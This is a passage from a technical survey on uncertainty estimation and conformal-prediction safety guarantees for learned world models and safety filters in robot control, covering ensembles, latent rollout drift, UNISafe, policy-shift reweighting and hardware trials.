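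An option that takes less compute is to train one world model, freeze it, train several small networks ("heads") to predict its next latent state, and use their disagreement as the epistemic uncertainty. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use five or ten heads and report that a prediction with its uncertainty takes less than 0.1 seconds on a desktop computer. They also tried putting the ensemble inside the world model, with a shared encoder. On a simulated car, a safety monitor built on that version had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe states) of 91%, compared with 94% for the separate heads. They suggest the heads inside the model do worse because the latent states they must predict keep changing during training.

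Seo and colleagues measure disagreement with the Jensen–Rényi divergence. It has the same form as the mutual information used with ensembles, but with a kind of entropy that has an exact formula for mixtures of normal distributions. For two heads that predict the same variance σ² and means a distance Δ apart, it equals

ln 2 − ln(1 + exp(−Δ²/(4σ²))).

The disagreement score for two heads cannot exceed ln 2, and with K heads the limit is ln K. If two heads each predict 512 numbers and differ by only 0.2 standard deviations in every one, the score is already at 99% of its maximum. The score can flag disagreement, but it hardly distinguishes moderate disagreement from enormous disagreement, and no fixed multiple of it can bound an error that keeps growing.

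Epistemic neural networks, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2021, replace the separate heads with one network that takes an additional random input, the epistemic index. Each value of the index gives one complete function, and the spread of predictions across values measures the uncertainty. In the version that needs the least compute, a small network takes the index and the features of a large model and adds a correction to the large model's output. Part of this correction comes from a random network that stays fixed during training. The trained part learns to compensate for this random part where there are data, but elsewhere the random part still makes the predictions differ. The size of the spread far from the data therefore depends on the scale of the random network, which the designer chooses, just as the designer of a Bayesian neural network chooses the prior over weights.

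A learned error predictor directly estimates how likely the model is to be wrong, without using disagreement. Mei and colleagues train one for a video model that predicts what a robot arm's camera will show after given actions. A network reads the video model's internal features and outputs, for each small patch of the latent video, the probability that the prediction is within a chosen distance ε of the truth. Its loss is the squared difference between this probability and the outcome (1 if the patch was accurate, 0 if not). One pass gives a map of the parts of the predicted video that are likely to be wrong. In one example, a green object appears from nowhere in the gripper in the predicted video, and the map marks it as uncertain.

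On held-out videos from DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.07. Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 runs on a real arm with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, objects or grippers, where the average difference was 0.10. But, as with the model of the wet floor, a model can be calibrated on average and still give little information about its error on a particular patch. The rank correlation between confidence and error, which would be −1 if confidence perfectly ordered the errors, was −0.37 for a version trained with a single ε and −0.17 for the version that accepts any ε.

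The predicted probability also combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. If a gust decides where an object lands, even a perfect video model will often show the wrong landing place, and the error predictor should flag it. A controller that only wants to avoid harm can use this combined probability, but it doesn't show where more data would help. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical calibration guarantee holds only within the training distribution. Like the second model that predicts excess loss, the error predictor has to extrapolate wherever it had no errors to learn from.

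### Long rollouts drift back to familiar states

For low-dimensional states, an ensemble's disagreement tends to grow as a simulated run goes wrong. Berger and colleagues tested whether this also holds for recurrent state-space models on four simulated tasks with only images as input: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move. They trained each model for a million steps with five random seeds, using normally distributed latent variables in one version and categorical ones in another. They measured uncertainty as the disagreement among five small heads that predicted the next latent state.

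To compare latent states with reality, Berger and colleagues added a decoder that maps z to body positions, and replayed the same actions in the simulator. For each trained model, they chose the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and ran ten 50-step rollouts from each. In some rollouts the model received a new image at every step, and in others it predicted everything after the start without new images.

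When the model received new images, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts, and its error from unfamiliar starts shrank as the images corrected the latent state. In the imagined rollouts, the error grew from both kinds of start, but the uncertainty did not grow with it. The uncertainty stayed low from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it began high but soon fell to the same low level. The decoder is unlikely to be the cause, since it read positions accurately when images were available.

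Berger and colleagues propose as an explanation that the latent transition pulls rollouts towards regions that the training data cover well. The one-variable machine from earlier, whose next state is 1.2x + u, shows how this can happen. Suppose the motor's force u cannot exceed 0.7 in size. The policy u = −0.7x then halves x at every step as long as x is between −1 and 1. If all the training data come from that range, a model can fit them perfectly by predicting that x always halves. From x = 4, it predicts 2, then 1, then 0.5, and after ten steps 0.004. Given the same actions, the real machine goes to 4.1, then 4.22, and after ten steps it is at 13.8. From the third step on, the imagined state is in the middle of the training data, where the heads agree and predict correctly for that state, but the real machine is in a different state.

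The agents in the experiment were already good at their tasks, so the familiar regions mostly had high rewards. Imagined rollouts systematically overestimated the reward, while predictions with new images were accurate. An agent that learns from its imagined rollouts may therefore learn to rely on recoveries that do not happen.

The evidence that uncertainty does not track error is quantitative, covering 500 rollouts for each task, model version and kind of start. The evidence that rollouts are drawn towards familiar regions is weaker. It consists of two-dimensional projections of rollouts from the best run on each task, and Berger and colleagues describe it as qualitative. They did not test other latent model designs. By contrast, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) reports that the variance across five networks closely followed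 prediction error over long rollouts, but its model predicts the robot's own sensor readings instead of images. Even there, the scale of the uncertainty needed correction. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a later test of this approach, found that correction factors fitted for each prediction horizon on one model did not transfer to another.

Uncertainty tends to fall during a rollout, and one response is to train it to grow. Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026), in *Learning to Be Uncertain*, pretrain an ensemble on videos without recorded actions. The ensemble predicts frames at randomly chosen distances into the future, and the loss encourages the predicted variance to increase with the distance. After further training for control, the model clearly outperformed earlier ones on three sets of simulated tasks. However, a general rule that uncertainty should rise does not determine how fast. A pendulum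 hanging at rest is as predictable ten seconds ahead as one second ahead, whereas a pendulum balanced upright is not. The better task performance shows that the growing variance is useful for learning, but does not show whether it matches the model's errors.

### Treating uncertainty as a hazard

Seo and colleagues use disagreement in a safety filter, which lets any policy or human operator control the robot and overrides an action only when it looks dangerous. The filter rests on a value V(z), the smallest safety margin that the robot will encounter from z onwards if it acts as safely as possible:

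V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where ℓ(z) is negative if the robot has already failed, z′ is the next latent state, and the maximum runs over all actions. A negative V means that failure is unavoidable according to the model. The filter blocks an action if it would lead to a state where V is too low, and a backup policy takes over. A learning algorithm estimates V from imagined rollouts, so the model's errors enter V. In one of their examples, a simulated car drives into a forbidden region that was missing from the training data, and the world model predicts that it will jump to a safe place.

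UNISafe, a method by Seo and colleagues, counts any transition whose disagreement exceeds a threshold as a failure in its own right. The backup policy then learns to avoid both known accidents and states that the model cannot predict. The threshold is set by conformal prediction on held-out trajectories, which limits false alarms on familiar trajectories. It does not limit missed alarms, because there is by definition no sample of unfamiliar transitions to calibrate on.

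In the car simulation, the true V can be computed. When the forbidden region was absent from the data, the filter's balanced accuracy was 94%, but it fell to 71% with a slightly higher threshold and to 90% with a slightly lower one. When the data included 50 random trajectories, some of which hit an obstacle, UNISafe reached 94%, compared with 84% for the same filter without the uncertainty. With 500, both reached 97%, so the uncertainty helps mainly where dangerous states are rare in the data.

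A harder simulated task was to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with the plain variance of the heads' predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |

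The plain variance gave the fewest failures, but it did so by stopping the robot so often that over a quarter of the attempts never finished.

Seo and colleagues also trained a policy with a standard uncertainty penalty, and the policy failed in 63% of attempts. Adding the UNISafe filter to the same policy reduced the failure rate to 26%. A penalized policy can still take an uncertain action if the reward outweighs the penalty, whereas the filter blocks the action. However, a third of the filtered attempts did not finish.

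Seo and colleagues trained a world model on 720 trajectories, 90 of them failures, for a real robot arm that had to pull a block from a Jenga tower. They then replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse, and let a filter intervene. The tower fell in 8% of the runs with UNISafe and in 82% with a filter that considered only known failures, even though that filter had a more cautious setting. The difference is far too large to be chance, but with 50 runs the true failure rate of UNISafe could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The blocks also started in nearly the same arrangement each time. Seo and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee zero failures and assumes a familiar starting state and no unexpected disturbances. They add a rule that stops the robot and calls for help if even the backup action is too uncertain.

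The drift that Berger and colleagues found affects UNISafe less than it affects a method that uses only the uncertainty at the end of a rollout. UNISafe's V is the minimum over the whole path, so one alarm when the rollout leaves the familiar region is enough, even if the imagined state later returns. But Berger and colleagues also found that errors in rollouts from familiar starts built up with no rise in uncertainty at any step, and UNISafe would raise no alarm for these.

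### Adapting to measured errors

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) gives an example where disagreement between a world model's prediction heads fails as a warning even for a single step. The model was trained on a simulated car, and then a slippery zone was added where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle, and it was not noticeably different inside the slippery zone. The heads had all learned from the same ordinary driving, so they all made the same error when the road changed.

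Their own filter uses the model's actual prediction error, which it measures at each step by comparing the predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the new image. It sets a radius based on recent errors, then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction for the one with the lowest V. If that value is below the threshold, it blocks the action. When the model predicts well, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes. The measured error rose sharply when the car started to slip, and the filter steered away in time.

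In a simulated task with a robot arm next to a vase, the filter had the fewest failures when conditions matched the training data. When Cao and Bansal changed the model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but its disagreement crossed the threshold so often that the arm frequently stalled. The same kind of score was therefore too high in this task, although it was too low on the slippery road.

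In the hardware test, a robot arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings under three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. Under ordinary conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failed recordings. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many, but the other two rescued hardly any. When images were delayed by two-thirds of a second, the best of the older filters rescued half as many as the new one. The new filter's search takes about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 for UNISafe, which is fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

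The method comes with a theorem about the radius. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which the measured error exceeds the radius is at most

α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ),

where T is the number of steps, λ sets how fast the radius adapts, and the three α's are error rates that the user chooses. In the hardware test, α was 0.2, λ was 0.05, and the other two rates were 0.25. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the theorem then says that with 75% probability the error exceeds the radius on at most 56% of the steps. One excess can be enough for an accident, so this is a long way from a safety guarantee, and Cao and Bansal say that their method provides none.

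The filter is also reactive. It detects a slippery road only after the car has started to slip, which is too late if the first mistake is irreversible. It measures one-step errors, with a new image at each step. In Berger and colleagues' experiments, those errors were small from familiar starting points, but the imagined rollouts went badly wrong. V comes from imagined rollouts, so it can be wrong for reasons that the measured error does not reveal.

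### Do video models get chance right?

Large video models can also serve as simulators for testing robots, which requires them to reproduce random outcomes in the right proportions. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz et al., 2026) tests six of these models on nine scenes whose correct probabilities are known. The scenes include a die, a card drawn from a deck, a lottery drum, a roulette wheel, and a Galton board, in which a ball bounces through rows of pegs into one of 11 bins. Each model generated 32 videos of each scene from the same first frame and prompt. Another AI model identified the outcome of each video, and it agreed with human judges in 94% of the cases the judges checked.

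Sadeghi and colleagues measure miscalibration by the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the correct distribution. A model that always rolls the same number with a fair die scores 5/6, or 0.83, which was the score of Google's Veo 3.1. Of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough usable videos to test, 28 differed significantly from the correct distribution. With only 32 videos per combination, the test reliably detects only large deviations, so the other 16 may be miscalibrated too. No model was best in every scene. In the double pendulum scene, no model produced more than three usable videos out of 32, mostly because the rods bent or broke.

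These tests measure aleatoric uncertainty, because the first frame does not determine how the die will land. They don't measure whether a model's epistemic uncertainty is accurate. A model could reproduce all nine distributions and still make confident but wrong predictions about an unfamiliar machine. An excellent error predictor might also accompany a model that only generates videos of the die landing on four.

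The results still matter for safety. If gusts topple a pendulum in one run out of ten and the model always shows the most likely outcome, a planner could sample a thousand futures and none would include a fall. The results also cast doubt on using the spread of repeated samples from one model in place of an ensemble, which takes less compute. In Mei and colleagues' experiments, this baseline tracked the errors about as well as their own method. But the spread reflects the model's own randomness, which can be zero for a video of a die.

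### What a proof would need

In the three-step argument, a latent uncertainty would have to give the size of the set of plausible models. The drift towards familiar states does not rule this out. For the machine with the weak motor, the model's one-step prediction errors are 2.1 at the first step, 0.7 at the second and zero afterwards. The real machine multiplies any difference between two states by 1.2 at each step. Knowing these numbers would be enough to calculate the exact error, which is 2.1 after one step, 1.2 × 2.1 + 0.7 = 3.2 after two, and 13.8 after ten. The ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues grow in a similar way. Adding up the one-step errors without this growth would give only 2.8, and the uncertainty at the last imagined state would be zero.

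A safety proof needs a uniform bound on the one-step latent error and a Lipschitz constant for the real system. The learned model's constant may be too small, because its transition may pull together states that separate in reality. Disagreement between heads provides neither the bound nor the constant. The error predictor of Mei and colleagues gives each patch a probability that is right on average over ordinary data, and Cao and Bansal measure the one-step error only at states the robot has already visited, so neither method gives a uniform bound.

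Even with both numbers, the proof would be about latent states, whereas walls and obstacles are in the physical world. For the proof to apply there, situations that differ in safety would need different latent states, and the distance between those states would have to be convertible into metres. If the encoder maps a dry road and an icy one to the same z, a bound that contains the truth has to be wide enough for both.

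A Gaussian process on top of a frozen encoder, like the deep kernels of Reed and colleagues, would in principle supply the one-step bound, but only given a norm bound B on the latent dynamics. Engineers already struggle to justify B for a physical machine, and they know even less about a latent coordinate, whose meaning depends on the training run.

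## Held-out data: recalibration and conformal prediction

Recalibration and conformal prediction use a model's errors on recordings held out of training to draw conclusions about its future errors. Both work for any model, from a Gaussian process to a video network, and neither needs a kernel or a Lipschitz constant. They can therefore be used on models with latent coordinates, for which nobody knows how to derive a norm bound.

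Recalibration corrects the probabilities a model outputs. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) checks how often real outcomes fall below each predicted quantile. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below the model's 95% quantile, the method relabels it as the 80% quantile. With enough independent data from the same source, this makes any model calibrated on average. For a network that estimates depth from photographs, recalibration cut the calibration error from 0.055 to 0.024. A recalibrated forecast can still be too vague to act on, as with the model that predicted a 1% chance of slipping everywhere.

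### A region from nine errors

Conformal prediction gives a region instead of a probability, and its guarantee holds even for small samples. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Fit the model on one part of the data and keep the rest for calibration.
2. For each of the k calibration examples, compute a score that is large when the prediction is bad, such as the size of the error.
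3. Choose a failure rate δ, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position p = (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. If p is larger than k, the threshold is infinite.
4. For a new input, the region contains every outcome whose score is at most the threshold.

Suppose a model of the pendulum's next speed made errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.15 and 0.40 on nine held-out transitions. For δ = 0.2, p is 8, so the region is the prediction ± 0.15, the eighth-smallest error. For δ = 0.1, p is 9 and the region is the prediction ± 0.40. For δ = 0.05, p is 10 and the region is unbounded, because a bounded 95% region needs at least 19 held-out examples.

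The proof depends only on ranks. It assumes that the new error and the nine old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. It exceeds 0.15, the eighth smallest old error, only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which happens 20% of the time. The argument holds for any model, but a bad model gets a wide region.

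Dividing each error by the model's standard deviation σ makes the region wider where the model is less certain. The threshold then acts as a scaling factor β, so a threshold of 2.6 gives the region μ ± 2.6σ. This region has the same form as the uniform bound for Gaussian processes, but it guarantees coverage only on average. If 95% of the recorded transitions are slow swings, a 95% region can contain every slow outcome and miss every fast one.

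The stated coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 500 calibration errors and a 90% target, the coverage a user actually gets typically varies by about 1.3 percentage points, and with nine errors it varies far more.

### Covering a whole trajectory

A controller needs its prediction regions to hold at every step of a run. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) address this for a robot that moves among pedestrians. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will walk, and conformal prediction puts a radius around each predicted position. To keep the probability of any failure over T steps at or below δ, they calibrate each step at δ/T, since the probability that any step fails is at most the sum over the steps. The planner then keeps the robot further from each predicted position than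 the required safety distance plus the radius. If it can find such a plan at every step, the robot keeps the safety distance throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ.

A finite radius requires at least T/δ − 1 calibration trajectories, which is 399 for 20 steps at δ = 0.05 and 19,999 for 1,000 steps. The regions are conservative, and in a simulation with δ = 0.05 they contained 498 of 500 test trajectories in full, although 475 would have been enough. In a driving simulator, a car crossing an intersection with four pedestrians broke the safety distance in 1 of 100 runs. The theorem does not strictly cover those runs, because Lindemann and colleagues calibrated for 30 steps instead of the full 60 and let the planner relax the constraint when it could not satisfy it.

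Giving each trajectory a single score avoids dividing δ by T. The score can be the largest error over all the steps, with each error taken relative to the normal error for that step. Then 19 trajectories are enough for a finite 95% region. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses a score of this kind with optimised weights. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) bounds the gap between an approximate model and the true system over a whole trajectory, for a distribution of planning problems. Its guarantee holds over that distribution, so failures may be more frequent on an unusually hard problem.

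*Pixels to Proofs* applies the δ/T method to a latent world model. A network predicts the shape of the error region around each latent state, and conformal prediction sets the region's size. The planner must keep all its reachable states inside an ellipsoid that contains most of the calibration states. The method also calibrates its safety classifier on images that violate the constraint, which limits how often a dangerous state is classified as safe, whereas UNISafe's conformal threshold limits false alarms. The guarantee assumes that errors during planning are exchangeable with the calibration errors. The calibration data come from randomised runs with varied starts and goals, which supports this assumption only to the extent that those runs resemble the planner's own.

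### A new policy needs a new calibration

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how much a change in actions can reduce coverage. They used a released world model that predicts the features of a robot's next camera image, and kept it fixed throughout. Their data were 192 one-step transitions from 15 recordings of a real robot arm picking, pushing and folding. The model's error had a correlation of 0.80 with how far the arm moved.

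They then drew calibration data that favoured small movements and test data that favoured large ones. A parameter λ set the strength of the shift. At λ = 1.5, the largest movement was 20 times as likely in the test data as in the calibration data. The table shows how often regions with a 90% target contained the true outcome.

| Shift λ | Ordinary conformal | Reweighted | Reweighted, weights capped at 5 | Effective sample size |
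|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

The reweighting uses the density ratio, which is how much more likely a state s and action a are under the new policy than under the old one:

w(s, a) = [d_new(s)/d_old(s)] · [π_new(a | s)/π_old(a | s)].

Here d is the distribution of states a policy visits, and π(a | s) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s. The method weights each calibration error in proportion to its w, adds an infinite error with the weight of the new input, and takes the quantile of this weighted list.

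Suppose that in the pendulum example the errors of 0.15 and 0.40 came from hard pushes and the other seven from gentle ones. The old policy pushed hard 20% of the time, the new one pushes hard 50% of the time, and the states have the same distribution under both. The ratio of new to old probability is then 2.5 for hard pushes and 0.625 for gentle ones. For a new gentle push, the 80% region widens from ±0.15 to ±0.40. For a new hard push, the region is unbounded because two hard-push errors are too few to support 80% coverage.

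The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures this loss of data. It is about six for the nine pendulum errors, and was 73 for Mittal and Gupta's 500 at the strongest shift. Capping the weights at 5 raised it from 73 to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8% because capped weights correspond to a different policy from the one in use.

The ratio of an input's likelihood under the new policy to its likelihood under the old one is usually unknown, but a classifier trained to distinguish the two policies' inputs can estimate it. If the training set has equal numbers of both, an input that the classifier assigns to the new policy with probability 75% has an estimated ratio of 3. Training the classifier requires only states and actions, not outcomes. Mittal and Gupta prove that coverage falls short of the target by at most the total variation distance between the true new distribution and the one implied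 by the estimated weights. In their experiment, that distance was below 1%.

The experiment favoured the classifier because the shift depended on a single known quantity and the calibration and test data came from the same 192 transitions. A real planner changes many things at once, including which states the robot visits. Estimating that part of the ratio requires states from the new policy, and the robot may have to run the policy to collect them.

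Reweighting cannot handle actions that never occurred in calibration. The old policy's probability is then zero, so the ratio has no finite value, and the existing errors contain no information about the new ones, however they are weighted. This can go unnoticed when the ratio is estimated. Mittal and Gupta keep the classifier's output between 5% and 95%, which caps the ratio at 19. Suppose that 10% of a new policy's actions are of a kind that does not appear among 500 calibration errors. With the cap, such an action would get only about 4% of the total weight, so its 90% region would be finite and could miss every time.

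A planner that always picks the single best action is an extreme case. If the calibration data came from random continuous actions, the probability that they include exactly that action is zero, so the ratio is infinite. The optimiser in Thind and colleagues' chemical-plant experiments had the same effect on coverage.

One response is to restrict the policy instead of the claim. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a policy whose risk is known to be acceptable. A new policy may take any action with at most β times the probability that the safe policy gives it, so β is now a limit on the density ratio. The new policy can therefore become bolder only among actions that the safe policy already takes. The method chooses β by reweighting data from earlier policies.

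### When other people react

Reweighting also assumes that the same state and action always lead to the same distribution of outcomes. This assumption fails if a model predicts where a pedestrian will walk without accounting for the car's behaviour. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't affect the pedestrians, which they consider approximately true for a cautious car. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) uses the term "endogenous distribution shift" for a change that the controller causes, and looks for a safety margin that remains correct after other agents react to it.

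Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, instead add a margin for each policy change. They run the current policy many times and compute a conformal radius q. Lipschitz constants for the car and the pedestrian then limit how far a given change in the car's actions can move the pedestrian's path, and the method adds this distance to q. The new plan depends on the radius and the radius on the new plan, so they solve for both together. If κ limits how far others can move per metre of change in the radius, and q is below the old radius r, the new radius is

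(q + κr)/(1 + κ).

In a simulation with quadcopters, r started at 8 metres, and with q at 1.31 and κ at 0.6, the first round reduced it to 3.82 metres. After a few more rounds the radius settled at about 1 metre. No method caused a collision in that simulation, so it provides little evidence about safety. In a harder test with a simulated car and pedestrian, regions calibrated only once almost never covered the pedestrian's path after the car changed its behaviour, while the method with the added margin still met its 90% coverage target.

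This again requires a Lipschitz constant, now for human behaviour. A pedestrian's behaviour has no useful Lipschitz constant if a small change in the car's speed determines whether they step back or run across. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar offset for feedback controllers.

Changes in the environment can also cause shifts. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) considers changes that the system can observe, such as denser traffic. It uses a generative model to produce synthetic data for the current traffic density, and a robust form of conformal prediction to allow for the model's errors. The guarantee depends on a limit on those errors.

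### Correcting the threshold during operation

Online (or adaptive) conformal prediction does not assume exchangeability. It raises the threshold after each miss and lowers it slightly after each success. For a target of 10% misses, it could add 0.09 after a miss and subtract 0.01 after a success. Suppose the errors never exceed 1 and the threshold starts at 0. A miss can occur only while the threshold is below 1, so the threshold never exceeds 1.09. Total increases can therefore exceed total decreases by at most 1.09, so a run of 1,000 steps has at most 110 misses. This bound holds whatever the policy does and however the environment changes.

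*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses such regions to block a planner's unsafe actions among moving agents, and Cao and Bansal's filter adapts its radius in a similar way. But the guarantee limits only the total number of misses, not when they occur. In the example, up to 12 misses could occur in a row on the icy stretch of road.

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* applies the idea to tuning a machine. If the safety measurements are free of noise, the share of unsafe trials stays at or below a chosen rate α, with no assumption about the function being tuned. If they are noisy, the same limit holds with a chosen probability, given a known bound on the tails of the noise. SafeOpt aims for no violations but needs a correct norm bound. This method needs α above zero, and with α = 0.1,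 five of 50 trials may be unsafe. The guarantee suits the paper's example, a drug company that wants to limit how many of the molecules it tries have side effects, but it is no use for a robot that breaks at its first unsafe trial.

### Safety forecasts from camera images

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, use held-out data to calibrate a direct forecast of safety. Their models use recent camera images to estimate the probability that a system will be safe a given number of steps ahead. They tested the models on a simulated racing car, a simulated pole on a cart, and a small physical car that had to stay in its lane. Recalibration helped a great deal in most cases. For example, it reduced the calibration error from 0.28 to 0.07 for one network forecasting the physical car's safety 90 steps ahead.

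They then sort the forecasts into bins, draw many random samples from each bin, and compare the average forecast in each sample with the share of cases that were safe. The conformal quantile of these gaps is an error bound for the bin. On test data, the bounds held in 96% of cases for the racing car and the pole and in 99% for the physical car, against a target of 95%. The average bound was between 0.04 and 0.09, so for the racing car, the share of safe cases at a forecast of 90% could be from about 81% to 99%.

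The theorem covers only further samples from the same fixed recordings, so the evidence that the forecasts are calibrated on new drives comes from the test result. The bound applies only to the average over a bin, so a bin of 90% forecasts could consist of nine situations that are certain to end well and one that is certain to end in a crash. The controller also stayed the same throughout these tests. If an operator used the forecasts to override it, the distribution of situations would change and the forecasts would need to be recalibrated.

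In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), Zhong, Liu and Wang, who work at a robotics company, train a latent world model to estimate the risk of each candidate action. Adding a calibration term to its training reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.5 without loss of accuracy, but the model still missed 14% of collisions in simulation. They therefore use its estimates only to rank actions, and a separate check based on the robot's geometry and braking distance decides which actions are allowed.

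## Trials of complete systems in simulators and on robots

Tests on held-out data check a model's predictions in isolation. A complete system also has an optimiser, a starting policy, delayed sensors and a learner that keeps changing its behaviour, and only running the whole system tests these parts together. Researchers have done this on real robots since at least 2015, but the algorithm they ran has usually differed from the one in the safety theorem.

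### Early flights with Gaussian processes

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to run SafeOpt on a real robot, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. A small quadrotor had to move one metre to the side, and SafeOpt tuned the two gains of its position controller. The Gaussian process predicted the performance of each pair of gains and did not model the quadrotor's dynamics. Some of the 10,000 candidate pairs were certain to cause a crash, and an ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have begun with an unstable pair. SafeOpt tried 30 pairs, none of which performed below the threshold, and found gains that gave a fast and smooth response.

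No theorem applied to these flights. The intervals used β = 2, the kernel settings came from rough judgement, and the algorithm no longer used a Lipschitz constant, which would have needed tuning. The threshold was close to the starting controller's performance, so a small violation would only have meant flying somewhat worse than at the start.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes quadrotor flights in which a Gaussian process (GP) learned the part of the vertical acceleration that a simple physical model left unexplained. A numerical method used the GP's uncertainty intervals to compute the heights and speeds from which the vehicle could still avoid the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. A learning controller could act freely inside this safe set, even if it started untrained in mid-air, and a safety controller took over at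 the edge.

The GP's intervals held with a chosen probability at each state separately. A joint probability over many states would have given a stronger guarantee, but numerical methods could handle only about 25 states at once. The paper therefore also proposes a quick local check. Suppose the safe set allows for disturbances of up to 1.96 in either direction, and new measurements give an estimate of 1.5 ± 0.5 for the disturbance at the current state. The probability that the disturbance is within the allowed range is 82%. If the threshold is 90%, the safety controller takes over, even if the system is in the middle of the safe set.

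In one experiment the researchers introduced a disturbance that was not in the model's data. With the local check, the quadrotor retreated from the disturbed region and stayed safe. Without the check, it became unsafe in the same scenario.

### Gaussian process versions of ActSafe and SBSRL

In two simulated tasks, As and colleagues tested ActSafe with GP models. A pendulum had to stay below 6 radians per second, and a cart with a pole on it had to stay near the centre of its track. ActSafe stayed within these limits throughout ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with only the GP's mean prediction exceeded them, as did an exploration algorithm without a safety constraint. ActSafe ended with a lower final reward than either because it was more cautious.

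ActSafe's theorem requires the worst case over all plausible models. The tested version instead simulated several copies of the system for each plan, drew each copy's next state at random from the Gaussian process (GP) prediction, and took the highest cost among the copies. Because the draws are independent at every step, their deviations from the mean tend to cancel. Suppose that errors add up over 100 steps and the GP's standard deviation is 0.1 at each step. If the model is wrong by two standard deviations in the same direction every time, the real system ends up 20 units from the prediction, while the furthest of 30 copies in that direction is typically only 2 units away. The tested version is therefore much less cautious than the proved one when the model's errors persist.

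Vignola and colleagues ran SBSRL on the same two tasks with five random seeds each. SBSRL satisfied the constraint in every episode, came close to the optimal reward, and learned the pendulum task faster than ActSafe. Planning with the mean alone led to violations on both tasks.

The trials used 30 sampled models. With a norm bound of B = 2, a closeness of ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower limit calculated earlier is 340 million samples for a system with four state variables, such as the cart and pole, and about 40,000 for one with two, such as the pendulum's angle and speed. Accepting a looser match would not reduce the limit to 30, because with B = 2 and two variables the formula gives at least 249 samples however large ζ is.

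The main experiments also drew the samples step by step, as ActSafe does, which the SBSRL theorem doesn't cover. In a separate comparison, Vignola and colleagues drew whole functions from the prior and kept them throughout learning, as the theorem requires, but again drew only 30. This version had no violations. A third version, which drew new functions from the updated GP in each episode, had small violations on the cart task. Their mean (0.025) and standard deviation (0.057) across the five seeds match what would result if only one seed had violations, so the difference between the versions could easily be chance.

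### Neural versions in simulators

For camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of latent world models and adds their weighted disagreement to the predicted cost. With a large enough weight, this sum would be an upper bound on the true cost, but As and colleagues tuned the weight as an ordinary hyperparameter. After a warm-up of 200,000 steps, ActSafe exceeded the cost limit much less than three earlier algorithms on simulated navigation tasks. It did not eliminate violations, and it broke the constraint once on a harder set of tasks with sparse rewards.

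The choice of optimiser also mattered. With the same kind of uncertainty estimate and the same warm-up but a different optimiser, ActSafe did not stay within the limit throughout learning. The better optimiser requires unbiased estimates of costs and gradients, which As and colleagues acknowledge they cannot formally guarantee. Even a perfect confidence bound would therefore not have made the neural version provably safe.

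Wendl and colleagues used the neural version of SOOPER in all their experiments. The theorem assumes a uniform bound that has not been proved for this version's ensemble. They trained the conservative policies in simulators with the wrong dynamics, and SOOPER then learned on the correct dynamics. For example, the pole on the cart had a different length, and the simulator for a racing car left out the interaction between tyres and ground. SOOPER stayed within its cost budget on all five tasks, and its reward was about as high as, or higher than, that of the competing methods that also did so.

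SOOPER satisfied the constraint in two further tests that changed the source of the starting policy. In one, it learned to swing up a pole from small greyscale images, using a dynamics model built on the features of a pretrained image encoder. In the other, it started from a policy trained on two million recorded transitions.

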